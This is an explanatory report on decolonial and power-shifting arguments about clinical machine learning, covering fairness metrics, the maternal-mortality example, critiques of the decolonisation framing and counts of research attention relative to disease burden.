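# Decolonial and power-shifting approaches to machine learning in health care

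## How health-care models are made and what "decolonial" means

Decolonial and power-shifting approaches to machine learning in health care are arguments about who decides what medical prediction software is for. Researchers who take these approaches ask whether a project moves power and benefit toward underserved patients, whose health needs go unmet more often than other people's because of poverty, place, race, sex, language or legal status. They also want predictions to be accurate, and equally accurate for different groups, but they do not think that is enough. They focus mainly on the start of a project, when someone picks the problem. They argue that this person usually works for a well-resourced institution, meaning a hospital, university, funder or company with the money, data and staff to begin.

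### Models in the clinic

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. To build one, developers collect records of past patients. Each record holds some features (age, blood tests, the pixels of a scan) and a target, the quantity the model should predict. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the "loss function", a formula that measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded targets. Developers then test the model on records they held back from training. If it does well, a hospital may start using it on new patients, whose targets are not yet known.

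Some models help with diagnosis. Google's Automated Retinal Disease Assessment analyses retinal scans for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, count it among the first AI tools to do this accurately. Other models help to ration scarce resources. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, a fairly simple statistical model, estimates a patient's risk of progressing to kidney failure, and *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) describes its use in deciding which patients a kidney specialist should see first. When a rationing model underestimates a patient's risk, the error harms that patient, as a missed diagnosis would, and also gives their place to someone else.

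### Five stages, followed through one example

In *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) divide the making of a model into five stages, which are problem selection, data collection, outcome definition, algorithm development and what happens after deployment. They illustrate all five with the case of Black mothers in the United States, drawing on separate studies rather than on a single model that failed these women at every stage.

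The United States had 649 maternal deaths in 2024, or 17.9 for every 100,000 live births, according to Hoyert's federal report *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024*. The report counts deaths during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from causes that the pregnancy or its management brought on or made worse. The rate was 44.8 among Black women (Tsai 2026, *NCHS Releases Final 2024 Maternal Mortality Data*) and 14.2 among white women (American Hospital Association, *CDC finds maternal mortality rate dropped in 2024*), a ratio of a little over three. Chen and colleagues also wrote "three times", but took the figure from a study of deaths between 1987 and 1990. They call the gap an injustice and not only a difference, because they connect it to a history that includes gynaecological experiments on enslaved women and forced sterilisations.

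*Problem selection* is deciding which health problem a model will address. Chen and colleagues describe maternal mortality as understudied, so injustice can begin before anyone gathers data. Funding and the make-up of the research workforce both influence the choice. At the National Institutes of Health, the largest funder of clinical research in the United States, a higher fraction of Black scientists' proposals concern community and population health, and white scientists' proposals are more likely to be funded.

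The next stage is *data collection*. Three quarters of Black women give birth at hospitals that serve mostly Black patients, and those hospitals have higher rates of maternal complications. Their records may differ in quantity and quality from those of other hospitals, and a model trained on one set may predict poorly for patients in the other. Privacy rules also limit the data, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholds figures for any county with fewer than ten deaths from a given cause. The country had 649 maternal deaths in 2024, so at most 64 of its roughly 3,100 counties could have reached ten. Researchers who want to know which local conditions kill mothers have very little public data.

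*Outcome definition* means choosing what the model predicts. A general definition of "maternal complication" might leave out conditions that affect Black mothers more, such as fibroids (benign growths in the womb), an example Chen and colleagues mention. Diagnosis codes can also mislead, because hospitals write them mainly for billing. Some developers predict a patient's future cost as a stand-in for need, which underestimates need in a group that costs less because it gets less care than it needs.

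During *algorithm development* the main danger is confounding, where a hidden factor influences both an input and the outcome and creates a false link between them. In a well-known case, hospital staff treated pneumonia more aggressively in patients who had asthma. More of those patients survived, and models trained on the records then rated asthma as a sign of low risk. Racial bias can confound in the same way. Chen and colleagues report that Black mothers in the wealthiest neighbourhoods of Brooklyn have worse outcomes than white, Hispanic and Asian mothers in the poorest, so a model that leaned on income and address would be too optimistic about them. (The reference they attach is to a study of pain assessment, so the Brooklyn comparison needs a better source.)

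A firmer case from the same field is a calculator, introduced in 2007, that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It used race and ethnicity as inputs and gave African American and Hispanic women a lower chance of success. Chakradeo and colleagues think income, education and insurance probably explain the original correlation between these inputs and success. They write that reliance on the calculator steered non-white women disproportionately toward caesareans, which carry more surgical risk and a slower recovery. The calculator's makers removed race in 2021.

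*After deployment*, a model's errors become part of routine decisions. A biased risk score in a hospital with many Black patients could disadvantage them automatically and at scale. Models also tend to perform worse when used in a new hospital. Chest X-ray models that did well on images from their own hospital degraded quickly on images from another. Most Black women give birth in a distinct set of hospitals, so a maternity model built elsewhere could perform worse for them. Chen and colleagues recommend auditing for harm in each patient group, because an average over all patients can hide it.

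### Fairness in the usual sense

Computer scientists who work on bias generally use "fairness" to mean a property of a model's predictions. The most common version is group fairness, which requires a model to perform similarly for groups that the developers define in advance, such as women and men or rural and urban patients. There are several ways to measure this. Equality of opportunity requires the model to catch the same share of the people who are ill in each group. Equalised odds also requires it to wrongly flag the same share of healthy people in each group. Predictive rate parity requires positive results to be correct equally often in each group, and negative results likewise.

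These criteria can conflict. Suppose that in each of two groups, a model flags 80% of the women who will have a complication and 10% of those who will not, which satisfies equalised odds. In a group of 1,000 where 200 women will have the complication, the model flags 160 of them and 80 others, so two-thirds of its flags are correct. In a group of 1,000 where only 50 will have it, the model flags 40 of them and 95 others, so fewer than a third are correct. As long as the complication is more common in one group, only a model that makes no mistakes can meet both criteria. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls such incompatibilities one of the field's foundational results and concludes that developers have to choose openly between ethical trade-offs.

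Group fairness dominates the medical literature. In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 attempts to reduce bias, found in a search that ended in November 2022. All 35 measured success with group fairness metrics, and none took place in a working clinic. The lack of testing in clinics matters if Narayanan (2025) is right, in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

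Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that the leading definitions of fairness accept any inequality that differences in "merit" can justify, consider only how the algorithm itself treats people, and ignore inequality within a group. They propose examining the distribution of power and an algorithm's causal effect on inequality. On power, Abebe and Kasy (2021) ask in lecture slides on the same work who gets to pick the objective function, the quantity that the algorithm is designed to optimise.

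The distinction matters because a model might detect dangerous bleeding equally well in Black and white mothers and still save no one if the hospital has too few staff to respond. Also, no one can compute a fairness metric for a model that no institution chose to build.

### Coloniality, decolonial and power-shifting

Colonialism is the direct rule of one people over another's land, labour and institutions. *Coloniality* refers to the patterns of power, knowledge and labour that began under that rule and outlast it. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano wrote of the "coloniality of power", which *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) summarises as control over authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge and subjectivity. *The sociology of artificial intelligence development and utilisation in Africa* (Jegede, Akanle and Olaniyan, 2026) gives examples of each, including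 governments and armies for authority, land and labour for the economy, the family for gender and sexuality, and education for knowledge and subjectivity. In health research, coloniality can appear as unequal control over funding, authorship, leadership and the research agenda, according to *Progress and challenges in decolonizing global health research partnerships* (Kaufman, Garza Zuazua and colleagues, 2026).

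Medicine was part of colonial rule. Kaufman and colleagues write that colonising countries often attended to disease insofar as it affected their own ability to take land and trade, and schools of tropical medicine such as London's, founded in 1899, grew out of that interest. In *Machine learning and health need better values*, Ghassemi and Mohamed (2022) write that the genocide in Namibia, then a German colony, involved developing new methods of medical sterilisation. They discuss it alongside the syphilis study at Tuskegee, in which US government researchers left African American men untreated to gather data. Because Tuskegee was not in a colony, the study counts as coloniality only in the broader sense, which includes racial hierarchies that colonisers invented or used and that survive in independent countries.

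Much of this literature divides the world into a Global North of richer, mostly formerly colonising countries and a Global South of poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones. The division is rough. In *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI*, Eke, Chavarriaga and Stahl (2025) describe China as historically colonised but also name it among the few countries that dominate AI. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn that pairs such as "North and South" can reduce people's lives to a simple opposition, and that theorists can slip into speaking for the oppressed.

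Taking a *decolonial approach* means looking for coloniality in a practice and trying to undo it. Writers use different terms. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish territorial decolonisation, the end of colonial rule, from structural decolonisation, which targets the habits of economics, language and thought that remained. Eke and colleagues use "decolonisation" only for the first and call the second "decoloniality". In an analogy they borrow, decolonisation is getting a stranger out of the house, and decoloniality is the cleaning, repair and refurnishing that the owners then do to suit themselves.

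Views also differ on how much has to change. Mohamed and colleagues describe three. The first rejects imitation of the West and rebuilds knowledge around other histories and problems. The second keeps existing methods but makes real room for alternatives. The third examines science from the perspective of marginalised people, puts their needs at the centre of design, and considers whose interests the work serves. Chen and colleagues' advice to choose historically understudied problems is closest to the third. Official practice seldom goes that far. Eke and colleagues reviewed 39 documents on assessing the impact of AI and found that they regularly mention consulting stakeholders but rarely address who defines the problem.

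*Power-shifting* means moving the ability to decide, refuse or contest toward people who now lack it. This differs from giving people benefits, although writers often conflate the two. Chen and colleagues call for machine learning to shift power and offer California as a model. The state reduced racial disparities in obstetric haemorrhage, or heavy bleeding around childbirth, by having staff weigh blood-soaked sponges, so that they treated all women on the basis of the same measurement. The benefit was real, and large if it prevented deaths, but nothing in their account suggests that mothers gained any say over what hospitals measure or how they respond. Giving patients a seat on the committee that chooses a hospital's next model, with a vote that could stop the project, would shift power even if no one's health improved.

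### Disease burden and the vocabulary of trials

To judge whether research attention matches need, researchers want a common unit for very different illnesses. The usual one is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, and one DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The *disease burden* of a condition is the sum of two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived in ill health × a severity weight

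The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If a woman dies in childbirth at 30 and her remaining life expectancy in the reference table is 55 years, her death adds 55 DALYs. Ten years lived with a condition weighted 0.2 add two DALYs.

The weights are judgements about how bad a condition is, and the totals depend on records that many countries lack. Chen and colleagues cite a World Health Organization finding from 2001 that only 9 of its 46 member states in sub-Saharan Africa could supply death statistics for a global assessment. Statisticians estimate the missing numbers, so burden figures are often least certain for the populations discussed here.

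This report also uses three terms from clinical trials. In a *randomised trial*, researchers use chance to decide who gets an intervention and who gets the alternative. The groups then differ only by luck at the start, so a later difference too large for luck to explain suggests that the intervention caused it. *Cluster randomisation* assigns whole clinics or villages instead of individuals. It suits a tool that staff cannot easily use for one patient and ignore for the next, but it usually requires more patients because people in the same clinic tend to resemble each other. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around a result, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

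## The argument that machine learning should shift power to underserved patients

### The main texts

In 2020 the machine-learning researcher Pratyusha Kalluri published an essay in *Nature* called "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". Kalluri argued that "good" and "fair" are so vague that the makers of almost any system can claim it is both. Asking about power is more demanding because it requires identifying who gains control and who loses it. Kalluri also wanted people whom AI could exploit to shape AI projects. The essay was about AI in general, so a hospital that wanted to act on it would still need to know whose power to examine and how they came to have it.

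Mohamed and colleagues offered a historical answer in the same year. They borrow the idea of a *metropole*, a centre of power, and a *periphery*, which has less power and contests the centre's authority. They suggest that technology companies now act as metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. They sort the resulting harms into algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

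*Algorithmic oppression* occurs when automated decisions favour one social group and disadvantage another. Examples include predictive policing, a recruitment tool that discriminated against women, and an American algorithm that used health spending to choose patients for extra care and so rejected Black patients at a higher rate.

*Algorithmic exploitation* happens while companies build and test a system. Annotation firms pay people very little to label training data, often in formerly colonised countries with weak labour laws, although Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the work also brings economic development and flexible hours. Some companies test software abroad because the law at home would forbid it, which critics call ethics dumping. The main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Mohamed and colleagues say it tested its tools on Nigeria's 2015 election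 and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. The Kenyan election doesn't fit this account well, since it came a year after the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump.

*Algorithmic dispossession* is the concentration of assets, rights and authority in a minority through rules and institutions. As examples, Mohamed and colleagues cite the debate over ethics guidelines for AI, which richer countries dominate, and the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows that they thought ignored their interests. Mohamed and colleagues also include "AI for good" projects in poor countries in this category. They attribute the failure of many development projects to paternalism and excessive faith in technology, and they prefer systems that communities own and help to develop.

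A shorter version of the argument, published in Boston Review, adds that oppression appears once a system is in use, while exploitation and dispossession arise during research and design. This timing matters for medicine because fairness metrics test a finished model, so they can detect some kinds of oppression but not exploitation or dispossession.

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics in response. In *critical technical practice*, engineers question the assumptions and politics of their work while they do it, instead of leaving ethics to a separate review. In *reverse tutelage*, people at the centre learn from people at the periphery. In one case they cite, users exposed the limits of a model that scored text for toxicity, and its makers documented improvements in later releases. The third tactic is to support political communities that can contest a system or get it reversed. They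 name grassroots groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation. Only this last tactic clearly changes who decides, because engineers can reflect on power and learn from patients without giving them a say in decisions.

Ghassemi and Mohamed applied these ideas to health care in 2022. They write that a research community's values often depend on who holds power in it. If funders favour the clinical problems of certain communities, clinicians may specialise in those and neglect others. If regulators judge a product by its average performance, companies may not bother to guarantee that it works for minorities.

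Ghassemi and Mohamed's most specific criticism is that institutions holding patient records can cite privacy when they refuse outside researchers, while selling the records or using them for their own research. One possible technical fix is *federated learning*, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends back only the model's updated numbers, so the records never leave the hospital. Ghassemi and Mohamed think this would not solve the problem if the hospital's real motive is profit or scientific advantage, and they want regulators to set clear rules for access. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary "Hospital A" and name no real hospital, so they don't show how often hospitals act on these incentives.

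But wider access would not necessarily give patients more control. Ghassemi and Mohamed also describe how researchers collected genetic data from the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, to study diabetes, and from the Nuu-chah-nulth of British Columbia to study rheumatoid arthritis. Neither study found a useful link, and the data were then used in unrelated research on subjects such as schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration. Opening Hospital A's records to outside researchers would shift power from the hospital to the researchers, and patients would have as little say as before. Several of the remedies that Ghassemi and Mohamed suggest, such as publishing performance figures for each patient group, would not necessarily give patients more control either.

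Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav (2026), in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, argue that reducing bias treats a symptom, and that the better question is "Who owns this model, and who benefits from it?" They consider data sovereignty, the authority of a people or state over data about it, insufficient because control tends to lapse once the data leave the country to train someone else's model. They demand *cognitive sovereignty*, which adds authority over which patterns a model treats as significant, which kinds of medical knowledge it draws on, and who can maintain and change it. Under their proposal, communities would hold a binding veto over any deployment.

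Their leading example is an AI assistant for clinicians in Nairobi that uses OpenAI's technology. They accept that it reduced errors, but object that Kenya's health system gained no ownership of the model and no share of its commercial value. They also write, without citing a source, that the clinics' patient data went to train OpenAI's models, though their complaint about ownership does not depend on this claim.

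Kakraba and colleagues are much more hopeful about federated learning than Ghassemi and Mohamed. They see it as a way to reverse a colonial flow, because the algorithm is sent south and the data stay where they are. But usually a coordinating server creates the first version of the model and combines the updates, and whoever runs that server can still choose the problem. People in Boston could still make the decisions about a model trained on records kept in Nairobi. Kakraba and colleagues partly address this by asking for regional networks under local governance, which would bypass Northern intermediaries. They also suggest that if a health system's data improve a company's model by some percentage, the health system should receive the same percentage of revenue, computing access or ownership. Revenue would benefit the health system, but ownership would shift power only if it came with a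 say over what the company does next.

### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in order. Assembled from their work, it runs like this:

1. The choice of a health problem limits who can benefit from a model.
2. Well-resourced institutions make most of these choices.
3. They choose according to their own needs, data and incentives.
4. Underserved patients therefore benefit less from machine learning than other patients do, relative to their needs.
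5. This inequality is unjust.
6. The power to choose problems should therefore move toward underserved patients.

The claim that the choice of problem limits who can benefit is strongest for single-purpose models. A calculator for births after a caesarean, for example, doesn't help someone with tuberculosis. But people sometimes find uses that the designers never planned, and Mohamed and colleagues hope that AI can become a "creole technology" that people adapt to local situations in original ways. A general-purpose language model also leaves much of the choice of problem to whoever deploys it, which in Nairobi was a company that runs clinics there. The developer still decides which languages the model handles well, what it costs and when to withdraw it. For such models, ownership and contract terms, which Kakraba and colleagues emphasize, may matter more than problem selection.

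The claims that well-resourced institutions choose which problems to study, and that they choose by their own judgment, are factual. Researchers have tested them by counting whose diseases and data get attention. The point about privacy explains one way this happens. An institution with many records will tend to pick problems it can study with those records, and it can refuse access to people who would have picked other problems.

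The claim of injustice needs a reason, since some inequalities are only unfortunate. Decolonial writers usually give a historical reason, which is that today's distribution of money, data and expertise continues one that colonisers imposed by force. Hellowell and Nayna Schwerdtle (2022), in *Powerful ideas?*, doubt this explanation. When they wrote, young and healthy people in richer countries were getting COVID-19 vaccines ahead of elderly people and health workers in poorer ones. They call this a historic failure, but do not think it obvious that coloniality caused it. Some health institutions that began under colonial rule now work to reduce inequality, which might be evidence of progress. They warn that misidentifying the cause leads people to the wrong remedies or to despair.

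The argument does not have to rely on colonial history. If everyone's health counts equally, it is hard to defend giving the least useful tools to the people with the greatest unmet needs, whatever the cause. Hellowell and Nayna Schwerdtle accuse some decolonial writers of abandoning this principle of equal concern by dividing humanity into oppressors and oppressed. An argument that starts from equal concern avoids that criticism. However, need alone cannot support a claim for repair against the particular states and institutions that gained from colonial rule, as history can. Without the history, it is also hard to call the argument "decolonial", though it is still "power-shifting".

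### From benefits to decisions

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. An unjust distribution of benefits is a reason to distribute benefits better, which can be done without shifting power. Suppose that a foundation in Geneva pays for a model that predicts heavy bleeding after birth, gives it free to rural clinics in Malawi and saves many lives. Patients in Malawi now benefit, but the foundation still makes the decisions. Defenders of the argument need a further premise to conclude that power over those decisions should also shift to patients, and they appeal either to knowledge or to self-determination.

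The argument from knowledge is that affected people understand their own needs better than outsiders do. The essay in Boston Review defends participatory methods partly because communities can supply context that researchers may not be able to appreciate. Even Hellowell and Nayna Schwerdtle, who reject much of the decolonial programme, agree that local expertise is often valued less than international expertise for no good reason, and that sidelining it makes global health less effective. Kakraba and colleagues give the clinical example of algorithms designed to detect pneumonia in rich countries, which do not allow for patients who also have malaria, as patients in sub-Saharan Africa often do.

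This appeal to knowledge is a weaker argument for shifting power than it may seem. The designers of a pneumonia model could have learned about malaria from a Malawian paediatrician, or from a published study, without giving anyone a vote. If outsiders can get the knowledge by asking, they should ask. The case for handing over the decision is stronger when they do not know what to ask or ignore the answers. The argument also favours whoever has the relevant knowledge, and that varies. A mother knows what the journey to the clinic costs and why her neighbours avoid the place, but an epidemiologist is more likely to know how many women in the district bleed to death.

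Hellowell and Nayna Schwerdtle distinguish respect for local expertise from the idea that oppressors and oppressed have different "ways of knowing". They find that idea far-fetched, and demeaning to the researchers and technical experts it classes as oppressed. The idea can also serve bad governments, some of which attacked Western knowledge during the COVID-19 pandemic to win support for ineffective policies. Cognitive sovereignty comes close to the idea they reject when it lets communities decide which knowledge systems a model may use. In the pneumonia example, however, the missing knowledge was ordinary medicine, which a better-informed engineer anywhere could have used.

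According to the argument from self-determination, people have a claim to decide matters that govern their lives, regardless of who knows more and even if outsiders would decide equally well. Amri, Filart and colleagues (2025), in *Decolonizing global health*, list agency and self-determination among the five kinds of action that writers on the subject propose. Kakraba and colleagues draw on the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics) and take "authority" to mean binding power rather than an advisory role. On this view, the Geneva project falls short even if it works perfectly, just as a doctor falls short by making the right choice for a competent patient without asking.

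Self-determination strongly supports a right of refusal. A community clearly has a claim over what happens in its clinics and to its records, but a claim over what a university in another country studies with its own money is harder to establish. Refusal also cannot get a model built, and a veto at deployment comes long after someone chose the problem. If underserved patients are to choose problems themselves, or through people they appoint, someone has to give them money, staff and computers. Kakraba and colleagues ask funders to pay for computing centres in poorer countries and to train data scientists there. Amri and colleagues quote others who want a "radical redistribution of funding" away from high-income countries. Hellowell and Nayna Schwerdtle expect the money to keep coming from richer countries, with a growing share from China, and think it will remain difficult to hold such funders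 accountable to people in the South.

The two appeals also depend on different evidence. If trials found that projects under local control produced no better health than projects run from Geneva, the result would undermine the appeal to knowledge, but someone who believes in self-determination could accept it without changing their mind.

### Benevolent funders and local elites

The Geneva project can also be used to argue against shifting power. A funder that wants to help the poor can look up which diseases cause them to lose the most healthy years, pick a neglected one and pay for a good model. Sharing control would add committees and delay, and people would go untreated in the meantime.

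Defenders can reply that if well-resourced institutions choose by their own needs and incentives, a generous choice lasts only as long as the funder's priorities do, and clinics that rely on the model have no recourse when those priorities change. Mohamed and colleagues would also point to development projects that failed because they were paternalistic. This is a good reason to distrust unchecked generosity, but it leaves room for remedies short of handing over control. A long contract or a legal duty to maintain the model would also protect the clinics, without giving patients any choice.

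The power that a foreign funder gives up may go no further than a ministry or a national university. Sharma and Sam-Agudu (2025), writing from India and West Africa in *Decolonising global health in the Global South by the Global South*, say there has been relatively little discussion of the South's own part in perpetuating coloniality. Nnodim Opara (2021), in *It's Time to Decolonize the Decolonization Movement*, complains that outside powers use "so-called indigenous political leaders" to hide the plunder of land and resources. India's caste system, which Contractor and Dasgupta (2022) discuss in *Is decolonisation sufficient?*, is another example. Stewart, Amsalu and colleagues (2026), in their review *Contemporary accounts and future directions for decolonising global health*, cite the two writers' point that colonisers used older inequalities of power in India. Those inequalities will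 remain if suppressed minorities have no representation in what comes after.

Most defenders accept the danger and answer that power must also shift within countries. Seye Abimbola and Madhukar Pai, whose definition Amri and colleagues quote, describe decolonising global health as removing "all forms of supremacy" from its practice, both within and between countries. Nnodim Opara wants women, the poorest people, the darkest-skinned people and the most disabled people at the centre of decisions.

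Not every proposal keeps to the aim of shifting power to patients. Kakraba and colleagues present Rwanda's National Health Intelligence Center, which opened in April 2025, as a model of cognitive sovereignty. It gathers real-time data from health facilities and community health workers across the country for disease surveillance and government policy. Their description mentions no veto for patients or villages. Yet they criticise Nairobi's AI surveillance system, which has roughly 1,800 cameras, because the authorities disclosed little about how it works and hardly consulted the public. A state that owns its health data has gained power over foreign companies, but whether its poorest patients have gained any depends on domestic politics. An agreement between a ministry and a foreign company can easily leave that question out.

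### What "decolonising" means

Other objections concern the word "decolonizing". Amri and colleagues searched seven databases for English-language articles on "decolonizing global health" published up to August 2023, and read the 91 that discussed its meaning in substance. They found no consensus on the meaning, but the articles shared three themes: unequal power between North and South, the legacy of colonialism, and *epistemic injustice*, which means wronging people by not respecting their knowledge. The proposed actions ranged from overhauling existing power structures to changing what students learn. Amri and colleagues chose not to assess whether any of these actions works. Stewart and colleagues later searched up to December 2024 and included 129 papers, 95 of which were commentary or opinion. They also found no accepted definition.

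Nnodim Opara argues that decolonisation can have several definitions because its meaning shifts with the speaker's history, location and access to power, and that demanding a single rigid one is itself a colonial habit. Variety also lets people work on different parts of the problem at the same time. This is a reasonable defence of a broad movement, but it helps less when someone wants to check whether a university or funder has kept a promise to "decolonise". If a new reading list and a transfer of budget authority both count, the institution will probably start with the reading list and may stop there. For a machine-learning project, one can avoid the dispute over definitions by asking who could have chosen a different problem, who could have stopped the project, and whether any of those people were underserved patients.

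A second complaint is that "decolonisation" has become a metaphor. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang made it in 2012 in "Decolonization is not a metaphor", an essay about countries such as the United States where settlers stayed. They use the word to mean the return of Indigenous land and life, and argue that applying it to other improvements, such as better schools, lets settlers feel less guilty without giving anything up. BlackDeer (2024), in *Countering Coloniality in Global Health*, similarly argues that global health has adopted decolonial rhetoric without challenging the underlying colonial structures. Amri and colleagues describe a related danger, which the public-health scholar Daniel Krugman calls "elite capture": powerful people in the North keep control of the agenda by adopting the language of decolonisation.

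Mohamed and colleagues could answer that they openly work on the structures that outlast colonial rule and never present this as a substitute for land. Nnodim Opara includes the return of stolen land and the payment of reparations among her demands, so for her the wider meaning does not replace the narrower one. Even so, the comparison between data and land is weaker than it sounds, because copying a hospital's records does not deprive the hospital of them in the way that taking land deprives a people of it. The hospital's patients can lose privacy, control over later uses and a share of the gains. Those losses can be serious, but a contract or a privacy law can address much of them, whereas no contract alone could undo the settlement of a continent.

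In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the word "decolonisation" for the end of colonial rule but objects, on behalf of the people it is supposed to free, to applying it to every idea or institution with a colonial past. He argues that this treats Africans as passive, when many of them examined modern science, law and democracy, took what they wanted and made it their own. In *Decolonizing "Decolonization" and Knowledge Production beyond Eurocentrism*, Eze instead argues that Western academics have appropriated the subject and turned it into a kind of intellectual crusade, thereby continuing the colonial habits of thought that they attack.

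Táíwò's objection is strong against any test that judges something only by its origin. *Decolonisation and Self-Regulation as Alternative Paths to Data Science Health Research Governance* (2025), on health research in Africa, describes an argument that would make any governance structure from high-income countries look like an attempt at colonisation. An African regulator who studied a European privacy law, judged it good and copied it would fail such a test.

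Other writers on decolonisation avoid the problem. In an article on malaria quoted by Amri and colleagues, Jesse Bump and Ifeyinwa Aniebo say that decolonisation means changing what knowledge gathered under colonial rule is used for and whom its users answer to, not rejecting the knowledge itself. Mohamed and colleagues likewise stress that colonised people changed opinion in the colonising countries through their own activism and revolt.

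Power-shifting in its plain sense may even require what Táíwò wants. If Kenyan clinicians have the authority to decide and choose an American model that uses standard Western diagnoses, the decision is theirs. A defender of cognitive sovereignty might reply that colonial schooling shaped the choice, and Nnodim Opara writes of "internalized colonization" that people must purge from their minds. The suggestion is not absurd, since education influences everyone's judgement. But respecting African decisions only when they reject Western medicine does not give Africans the power to decide.

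### A movement led from the North

Many of the people who call for power to move South work in the North. Of the 99 first-author affiliations that Amri and colleagues could classify, 22 were in low- or middle-income countries. Among all authors, the share was about 37%. In the later review by Stewart and colleagues, only 16 of the 129 papers came entirely from such countries. The AI literature is similar. Mohamed and colleagues wrote from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and from the University of Oxford. Kakraba and colleagues work at Tulane University in New Orleans, and they acknowledge this tension.

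Nnodim Opara, a physician in Detroit, argues that Northern institutions are colonising the decolonisation movement. They set up centres, win grants and design courses but leave out thinkers such as Frantz Fanon and Amílcar Cabral, and others take over local leaders' ideas. The essay *Missed Nuances in Tuberculosis Research* mentions a survey in which trainees from low- and middle-income countries knew less about "decolonizing global health" than trainees from rich countries.

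These figures are limited because both reviews covered only English-language work and classified authors by employer, so a scholar who moved from Lagos to London counts as British. Stewart and colleagues also found that papers from poorer countries proposed broadly the same ideas as the rest. This could mean that people in richer and poorer countries agree or, as Stewart and colleagues point out, that researchers everywhere trained within frameworks that rich countries set.

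Outsiders can consistently support another people's right to decide, and where they live does not make their argument false. But when they also specify what that people will want, such as community vetoes, local knowledge systems and regional computing networks, they cannot justify these demands by appealing to self-determination until the people concerned have adopted them. Kakraba and colleagues concede this when they write that communities in the Global South must ultimately define cognitive sovereignty themselves. Surveys of whether people in those communities accept the colonial framing are therefore evidence for or against the argument.

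### When a community's choice departs from measured need

Suppose that residents now hold the power to choose, and that their district can afford one project. Health officials estimate that a model for tuberculosis screening would avert 500 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) a year, and a model for managing back pain 200. The residents see both figures and vote for back pain. If the estimates are right, respecting the vote means losing 300 more years of healthy life each year the project runs.

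The residents may have noticed something the estimates leave out. Back pain may keep people from farming and lead to hunger, or few people may be willing to visit a tuberculosis clinic they distrust. DALYs do not count lost income or trust. Kakraba and colleagues describe an initiative in Lagos that works from priorities the community defined instead of tracking single diseases chosen in the capital. They associate such efforts with priorities that include malnutrition, illness after floods, and psychological distress. An outside planner who ranked problems by recorded deaths could easily miss psychological distress.

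But the estimates might be right, and the residents might care more about back pain. The appeal to knowledge then gives no reason to follow the vote, because nobody has overlooked anything. A defender of shifting power must say either that self-determination is worth losing 300 healthy years of life each year, or that the officials should overrule the district. The writers discussed here rarely address this choice, perhaps because they expect local control to improve health too.

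The vote also allows a majority within the district to outvote the patients with the greatest need, since tuberculosis is mainly a disease of poor people and back pain affects nearly everyone. Requiring every project on the ballot to meet a minimum expected benefit would partly protect those patients. It would also give considerable power to whoever set the minimum and estimated the benefits, most likely the health officials or the funder.

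## Counting studies: whose diseases, data and patients get attention

Researchers count papers, grants, datasets and patients, and compare the totals with estimates of who has which diseases, to test whether well-resourced institutions set the research agenda to suit themselves. Most of this work covers medical research in general, and the counts of machine-learning studies are newer and smaller.

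### Earlier figures on neglected diseases

The best-known figure is the "10/90 gap". The Global Forum for Health Research, which promoted research on the diseases of poorer countries, used the phrase in the 1990s to mean that 10% of the world's health research money went to diseases that caused 90% of the burden. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) note in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* that the precise basis for those numbers is disputed. People still use the phrase in the present tense, as Iwasaki, Kawanishi and Bazerbachi (2026) do in *Deus Sine Machina*, an editorial on AI in endoscopy.

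Chen, Pierson and colleagues report that 26 diseases associated with poverty accounted for 14% of the global disease burden but received 1.3% of spending on health research and development. They also compare two inherited diseases of similar severity in the United States. Cystic fibrosis, which is more common in white patients, received 3.4 times as much money per patient from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Private funding for cystic fibrosis was hundreds of times greater. Severity cannot explain these differences, although more promising research leads in one disease might explain part of them.

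In a 2021 study in *eLife*, Michael Lauer and colleagues at the NIH examined whether reviewers' dislike of Black scientists' topics could explain their lower success rate in winning NIH grants. Applications on the topics that Black applicants favoured did win fewer grants, mainly because the NIH institutes that handled them funded a smaller share of all the applications they received. Reviewers had scored these applications about as well as others. This suggests that the decision that mattered was how to divide the budget between institutes, which officials had made before the reviews began.

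### Papers and disease burden since 1999

Schmallenbach and colleagues assigned 8.6 million papers on particular diseases, published from 1999 to 2021, to 16 broad disease categories. They used a language model to link the subject terms in PubMed, the main index of medical research, to these categories, and checked the links against physicians' judgements. They then compared each category's share of the papers with its share of the global disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

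Cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases accounted for a larger share of papers than of disease burden. The reverse was true of cardiovascular disease, respiratory infections, and maternal and newborn disorders. The diseases with the most papers relative to their burden tended to be those that most affect North America, Europe and Oceania, where the share of research exceeds the share of the burden. Institutions would produce this pattern if they mostly studied the illnesses around them.

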